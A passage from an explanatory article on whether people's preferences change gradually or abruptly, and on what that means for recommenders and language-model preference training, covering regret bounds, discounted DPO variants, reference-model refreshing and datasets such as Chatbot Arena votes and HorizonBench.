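Logs also reflect both what people like and what they were offered. People can't click on what a site doesn't show them, and what it shows depends partly on its earlier predictions about them. A growing share of dramas in someone's history may reflect a new taste, a new recommendation algorithm or a good year for dramas. The order in which items are offered can also matter, as the comics experiment showed.

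A fair comparison would fit three models to the same people, identical except that one assumes fixed tastes, one gradual drift and one abrupt switches, and test how well each predicts ratings at several intervals into the future. If tastes are fixed, predictions for next year should be about as good as those for next week. If tastes drift randomly, the squared error grows in proportion to the interval. Abrupt switches can produce the same average growth in error, but concentrate it in a few people for whom predictions suddenly fail, so researchers would have to score each person separately. They would also need to offer some items at random, to separate people's tastes from the effects of what they were shown, and to run the test on simulated users to confirm that it can tell the models apart.

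None of these seven studies compares gradual drift with abrupt switches in otherwise identical models. Chang's and Song's teams predict later ratings with several rival models, and Zafari's and Xu's teams compare models in which tastes change with close static counterparts.

Individual records would also have to be dense. Prediction errors in Chang's tests are around 0.8 stars. If someone rated two films a month, all in one genre, and suddenly came to like that genre a full star less halfway through the year, their 24 ratings would differ from a steady decline by only about 1.5 standard errors. With a rating every day, the difference would be about six standard errors, and the jump would be clear.

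## What the choice of model means for preference-learning systems

We can't tell from existing records whether individual people's preferences change gradually or abruptly, but a designer has to assume some model of change before building a system. The formulas in earlier sections show roughly how much worse a system performs when that assumption is wrong.

### Three people and three ways of counting

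Suppose a system chooses among ten options for 10,000 rounds, so K = 10 and T = 10,000. It can lose at most 1/2 per round, or 5,000 in total. It might serve any of these people:

- Ann's preferences drift by the same tiny amount every round, for a total variation V of 0.5.
- Ben's preferences stay fixed except for four jumps, each of which moves some probability by 0.5.
- Cara's favourite never changes, but the probabilities in her preference matrix fluctuate 99 times, by up to 0.1 each time.

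The table leaves out constants and logarithms. S is the number of changes in the matrix, and N is the number of stretches with a single favourite.

| Person | (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | √(SKT) | √(NKT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 794 | 31,600 | 447 if her favourite changes once |
| Ben | 1,260 | 632 | 707 |
| Cara | up to 2,147 | 3,146 | 316 |

For Ann, the variation formula gives a memory of about 1,600 rounds. Her preferences move by about 0.08 in that time, and the sampling error is also about 0.08. At that loss per round, the total loss over 10,000 rounds is about 794. Her matrix changes in almost every round, so the number of changes, S, is about 10,000, and the switch formula gives six times the worst possible loss.

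Ben's four jumps add up to a variation budget of 2. The variation formula gives twice the regret of the switch formula because it also covers people who keep shifting slightly between near-equal options. To handle such people, the system discards its data every 630 rounds, or about 16 times, even though Ben's preferences change only four times.

With Cara, both formulas make the system prepare for changes that don't affect her favourite. Her fluctuations add up to as much as 9.9, which shortens the memory to 217 rounds. The system then learns the same favourite 46 times, adding about 47 to its regret each time, while a method that competes only with the best fixed option has total regret of about 316. Because Cara's favourite never changes, the system's dynamic regret with her cannot exceed its static regret, so the adversarial model's guarantee applies to her however much the rest of her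 matrix changes.

The last column relies on Saha and Gupta's theorem for switches, which also holds when we count only changes of favourite. Ben's four jumps make five stretches, so his figure is 707 instead of 632. This count gives good guarantees for all three people, but a designer who doesn't know the number of stretches, N, gets only the weaker guarantee N√(KT), or about 1,580 for Ben. Ann's figure would also be higher if two options stayed close and kept alternating as her favourite.

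These figures are for the worst case, and actual losses can be quite different. Suppose Ann's probability of choosing A over B falls steadily from 0.75 to 0.25. A system that settled on A early and never checked again would lose about 625, less than the 794 in the table. If the probability fell from 0.5 to 0 instead, the same system would lose 2,500, although the total variation is the same. The same system would lose 1,000 with Ben if each jump switched his probability of choosing A between 0.75 and 0.25.

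The table also omits logarithmic factors, which can be large. Saha and Gupta's bound for switches includes the factor ln(KT/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With δ at 1%, the factor is 16, which raises even 316 to about 5,100, more than the worst possible loss. The table therefore shows how demanding each assumption is, but its figures are not guarantees for as few as 10,000 rounds.

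### Underestimating change costs more than overestimating it

A designer who relies on a variation budget has to guess its size. If the guess is eight times too high, the system's memory is a quarter of its best length, which doubles the sampling error and therefore the regret. If the guess is eight times too low, the memory is four times too long, and the loss from outdated answers can quadruple.

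That is a reason to guess a high budget, but not for someone like Cara, because even the true budget makes the system forget too fast in her case.

### Rounds and calendar time

The formulas express time in rounds, but people's preferences change over days and years. Suppose a person's preferences move by a total of 0.5 each year and a system has ten options.

| How often the system asks | Change between questions | Recommended memory | Average loss per round |
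|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 0.00006 | 2 months | 0.08 |
| Every day | 0.0014 | 6 months | 0.24 |
| Every week | 0.01 | 11 months | 0.46 |
| Every month | 0.04 | 18 months | 0.75 |

The hourly system can treat the person's preferences as fixed for weeks at a time. For the monthly system, the formula gives a bound above 0.5, the worst possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

A system that gets one answer a month would do poorly at first even with someone whose preferences never changed, because twelve answers are too few to compare ten options. But its average loss would fall over time. The formula √(K/T) gives 0.29 after ten years, and the figure keeps falling. For the person whose preferences change by 0.5 a year, the average loss stays at 0.75 indefinitely, because the total change grows in proportion to the number of answers.

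When preferences switch abruptly, a system choosing among ten options needs stable periods of around 1,000 rounds to get its average loss down to about 0.1. That is six weeks of hourly questions, nearly three years of daily ones or 83 years of monthly ones. A system that asks once a month therefore can't relearn a person's preferences among ten options from scratch after every switch. It has to consider fewer options or use other information about the person.

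How often the system asks also affects which model fits. If it asks hourly, a bad mood that lasts a day spans 24 rounds and looks like a short stable period. If it asks monthly, it gets at most one answer during the mood, and that answer looks like noise. Even the hourly system should probably ignore the mood, because it needs about 40 rounds to learn a change of 0.5 among ten options.

Systems that discount old answers at a fixed rate per round forget a frequent user's answers much sooner than an occasional user's. With a discount of 0.99 per round, an answer loses half its weight after 69 rounds. That takes less than a day and a half for someone who uses the system fifty times a day, and sixteen months for someone who uses it once a week. There is no evidence that the frequent user's tastes change hundreds of times faster. Discounting by date would avoid this problem, though the best rate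 would still depend on how much data each person provides.

### A thousand people who each change once

Language models and many recommenders learn from large groups, whose average preference can change smoothly even if each member's changes abruptly, as in the example of first births. Suppose each of 1,000 people chooses short answers over long ones 75% of the time until a day of their own during the year, and 25% of the time after that. If those days are spread evenly over the year, the group's share of short choices falls in a straight line from 75% to 25%. The pooled record looks like Ann's, with a total variation of 0.5.

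A system that tracked the pooled record perfectly would give everyone short answers until the end of June and long ones afterwards. It would have no dynamic regret when judged by the group's average preferences. Yet someone who switched in January would get the wrong length for about five months, and the average person would get the wrong length a quarter of the time. A detector run on one person's choices could find the switch after a few dozen of them, but if the whole dataset has 10,000 comparisons, each person has supplied only ten.

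A pooled record can also drift when nobody's preferences change, because different people start answering. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated this effect from changes in people's preferences. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers kept only the 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models whose versions never changed.

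For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Among voters who could be followed for at least a month, it rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters also started out harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points per month. So individual change and the arrival of new voters both contributed to the trend.

Choices between the two answers were much steadier. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, and the 95% interval for its change over the whole period was about two points either way. A system trained on whether answers are acceptable would have faced considerable drift, while one trained on which answer is better might have faced little. In the film ratings, too, people's generosity changed more clearly than their tastes.

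Voters' preferences could have changed even though the overall share was stable, because the changes may have cancelled out or voters may prefer the same model for new reasons. Each "voter" is also a network address, which several people may share. Harder questions could have contributed to the trend, although controlling for the questions' recorded features barely reduced it.

Chen and colleagues removed most of the shift without modelling any individual. For each unchanged model, they estimated the monthly shift from votes on other unchanged models and subtracted it. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This works when a change affects all the options alike, but it would not help with the switch from short to long answers, where one option gains what the other loses.

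### Discounting old comparisons when training a language model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using an earlier version of the model as a reference. It treats a comparison from three years ago like one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add a discount for age and call the method NS-DPO, for "non-stationary". It minimises

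loss = −Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · log σ(hᵢ)

where T is the present, tᵢ is the date of comparison i, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), the curve from the Bradley–Terry model. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer a′,

hᵢ = τ [log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(a′)/π_ref(a′))]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and τ controls how strongly differences between the two models count. With γ = 1, this is ordinary DPO. With γ = 0.95 and a record of 100 time steps, the oldest comparisons have 0.6% of the weight of the newest, and the weights add up to about 20 steps' worth of data.

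The theory describes preferences by d numbers, θₜ, and assumes a known cap B on the total distance they move:

Σₜ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ ≤ B

This is a variation budget, so it permits sudden jumps. The recommended discount is γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)). With n comparisons spread over the whole period, Son and colleagues derive an error of order

d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

up to logarithms. The error is the gap in expected reward between the trained model and the best one, judged by the preferences that hold at time T. It says nothing about how well a system would have served people along the way, which is what cumulative regret measures. That suits a developer who trains a model on old data and then releases it.

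If B stays the same, halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many at the usual n^(−1/2) rate for fixed preferences. Collecting more comparisons in the same year lowers the bound, but collecting them over more years raises it if people keep changing at the same pace, because B then grows in proportion to n.

Taken literally, the rate can't hold for every path that the budget allows. If preferences change by the full budget in the last step, after the final comparison, the error stays large however big n is, since none of the data reflects the change. A cumulative error measure can tolerate this, because a change in the last round affects only that round. Bounding the error at the final moment requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how much preferences can change shortly before the model's release.

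### How the discount did in tests

Son and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and simulated all the preference drift. They measured accuracy, the share of new answer pairs in which the trained model ranked the currently preferred answer higher.

One test simulated a sudden change in preferences across 10,000 pairs by using one automatic scoring model to label the pairs from before the change and another to label the rest. The change came at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100, and the two models disagreed on between 50% and 100% of the pairs. When they disagreed on most pairs and the change came late, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than methods without a discount. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and matched it when there was no change.

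The large gap comes from the weights. If the switch comes at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect current preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. With γ = 0.95, the comparisons made after the switch carry about 65% of the weight.

NS-DPO again did better in a second series of sudden switches, from a scorer of helpfulness to a scorer of safety, and its lead was larger when the switch was more recent. But the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know. For a switch at step 81, their formula gives a γ of 0.76, or a memory of about four steps.

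In a test of gradual change, preferences moved from the helpfulness scorer to the safety scorer over the middle third of the record, and NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points. The formula printed for this test would produce two jumps with a drift back between them, which is probably a misprint. Another test used survey answers to questions about global issues, with preferences moving gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO reached over 60% accuracy, against about 55% for the methods without a discount. Adding the date to each prompt, so that ordinary DPO could learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

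The tests show that discounting works when preferences have moved and the newest labels are right, but not how often that happens. If choices between answers are as steady as those on Chatbot Arena in 2024 appear to be, a discount of 0.95 per step would throw away four fifths of the useful data in a 100-step record for little or no gain.

### Refreshing the reference model

DPO can also fall behind because its reference model is out of date. *ATLAS* (Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) proposes EvoDPO, which trains in phases and replaces the reference with a newer version of the model only if the new version scores better and its answers have not moved too far from the old one's. EvoDPO also keeps a window of recent comparisons.

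The accompanying theory again assumes a known variation budget V. For a window of T^κ rounds, the main terms in the bound on cumulative dynamic regret are

T^κ · V + T^(1 − κ/2)

The first is the loss from outdated comparisons, and the second is the loss from having too few comparisons. For a fixed V, the best choice is κ = 2/3. This gives regret of order T^(2/3), the same growth as in the earlier formula for a variation budget.

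Jeon and colleagues say that this theory isolates one mechanism and gives no guarantee for training a whole language model. It leaves out the accept-or-reject rule, the small set of candidate models and the approximate measure of how far a candidate has moved. The proof also assumes that the best option always leads the others by some minimum margin, so the favourite can only change in a jump. This excludes ordinary gradual change, such as when someone's taste drifts from tea to coffee and passes through a point at which they like both equally.

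The EvoDPO experiments contain no human preferences. The model writes programs, another program scores them, and the higher-scoring program counts as preferred. On the task with a drifting environment, EvoDPO without its helper models scored −0.5023, the same as the method with a fixed reference. The full system, in which other language models suggest improvements, scored −0.4993. EvoDPO did better on tasks such as solving equations, so refreshing the reference may well help a model improve itself, but there is no evidence yet that it helps a system follow people whose preferences change.

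### Real comparisons with dates

A few datasets record when real people expressed each preference. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each session. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to these six comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

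The researchers then trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later ones. For the people whose answers were least stable, in three of four tests, error increased with the number of questions since training. If their answers had only fluctuated around a baseline, error should have stayed level, so this suggests some change that lasted at least days. The evidence is weak because these people were selected for having answers that differed between sessions, and growing carelessness would also increase later errors.

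Keswani and colleagues conclude that the remedy should depend on why a person's answers change. Giving recent answers more weight suits a lasting change of mind, while training that tolerates wrong labels suits fluctuation. They also found that it is rarely possible to tell from a person's choices alone which of these is happening.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people through seven surveys in 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. Before a planned event, such as trying something new, each person rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

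Ordinary fluctuation could account for much of that figure, so it may not be the rate at which events change people. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points, about the same share of events would qualify. A rating taken two weeks later also can't show whether the new preference lasted. The dataset is still valuable because it covers everyday preferences over weeks, an interval the long panels miss.

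Preference data can go out of date even when people's preferences stay the same. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) used human corrections of an older system's translations to try to improve a newer system, whose own translations were already better than most of the corrected ones. Ordinary DPO made no measurable difference. A method that learned what the corrections improved, without imitating the corrected translations, raised the share of English-to-Hindi translations that passed every human quality check by 13.8 percentage points. Discounting the corrections by age would have been the wrong remedy, because they still contained useful information about style.

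### Choosing a method

Each common way of handling change works best under a particular model.

| Method | Change it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Steady drift | Old answers linger after a jump |
| Sliding window | Drift, or a jump when the window is no longer than the time since | Sensitive to the window's length |
| Change detection | Rare, large switches | Misses slow drift or repeatedly restarts during it |
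| Asking the person | Switches that the person has noticed | People may not notice drift, or may report a mood |
| Adaptive methods | An unknown mixture of drift and switches | Extra trials of options that the person dislikes |
| Long memory of all answers | Fluctuation around a fixed baseline | Very slow to follow a lasting change |

Discounting old answers works much like keeping only a window of recent ones. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per round, an average is about as precise as one from a window of 39 rounds. If someone's tastes reverse completely, new answers outweigh old ones after 14 rounds with the discount and after 20 with the window. After 39 rounds, however, the window contains only new answers, while old ones still have 14% of the discounted weight. In Son and colleagues' simulations, the discount was easier to set. Its accuracy stayed above 80% for γ from 0.5 to 0.97,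 while the window did best at 33 steps, exactly the length of the last stable period. When it is unclear how someone's preferences change, a mild discount is safer than a window.

Change detection would help Ben and the person who gives up meat overnight. For Cara, unless the detector monitored only the leading options, it would flag changes that don't affect her favourite.

Asking users what they prefer can replace much of the inference. Someone who has become a vegetarian knows it on the first day, while a system that learns only from dinner choices needs at least a week or two to detect the change. In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues measured how much a plain statement helps. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. The users' preferences changed after life events, which they mentioned without stating their new preferences. The best of 25 language models,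 Claude Opus 4.5, identified the current preference among five options 52.8% of the time.

When Li and colleagues added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 points. The models were less accurate when given only the most recent parts of the conversation, a kind of sliding window, than when given the full history. The latest statement of a preference was often the outdated one, so recency was a poor guide. The conversations were designed to contain only sudden changes tied to events, so they can't show whether asking the user would help with gradual drift.

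People's accounts of themselves also have limits. In the kidney study, the weight people said they gave to a patient's characteristics differed from the weight their choices implied. Asking people works best for concrete changes, such as a new diet. A well-timed question also annoys them less than a test offer of something they have given up.

Some recent assistants keep a written record of such changes. *TransMem* (2026) stores each update as a separate item that links the old preference to the new one, which amounts to a switching model expressed in words. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) records the evidence for each preference, the situations it applies to and whether it still holds. That could help an assistant keep Kate's wish for tea when sleepy separate from her later switch to coffee.

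Adaptive methods are the natural choice for a system that has many rounds with each person but no reliable model of how their preferences change. These methods must regularly retry rejected options, even with people whose preferences never change. A developer with a fixed dataset can adapt more simply by training with several discount factors and keeping the one that best predicts the newest comparisons. If the best discount factor is close to 1, the old comparisons are still useful. This check needs enough recent data to test on, and it can't detect a change that came after the last comparison.
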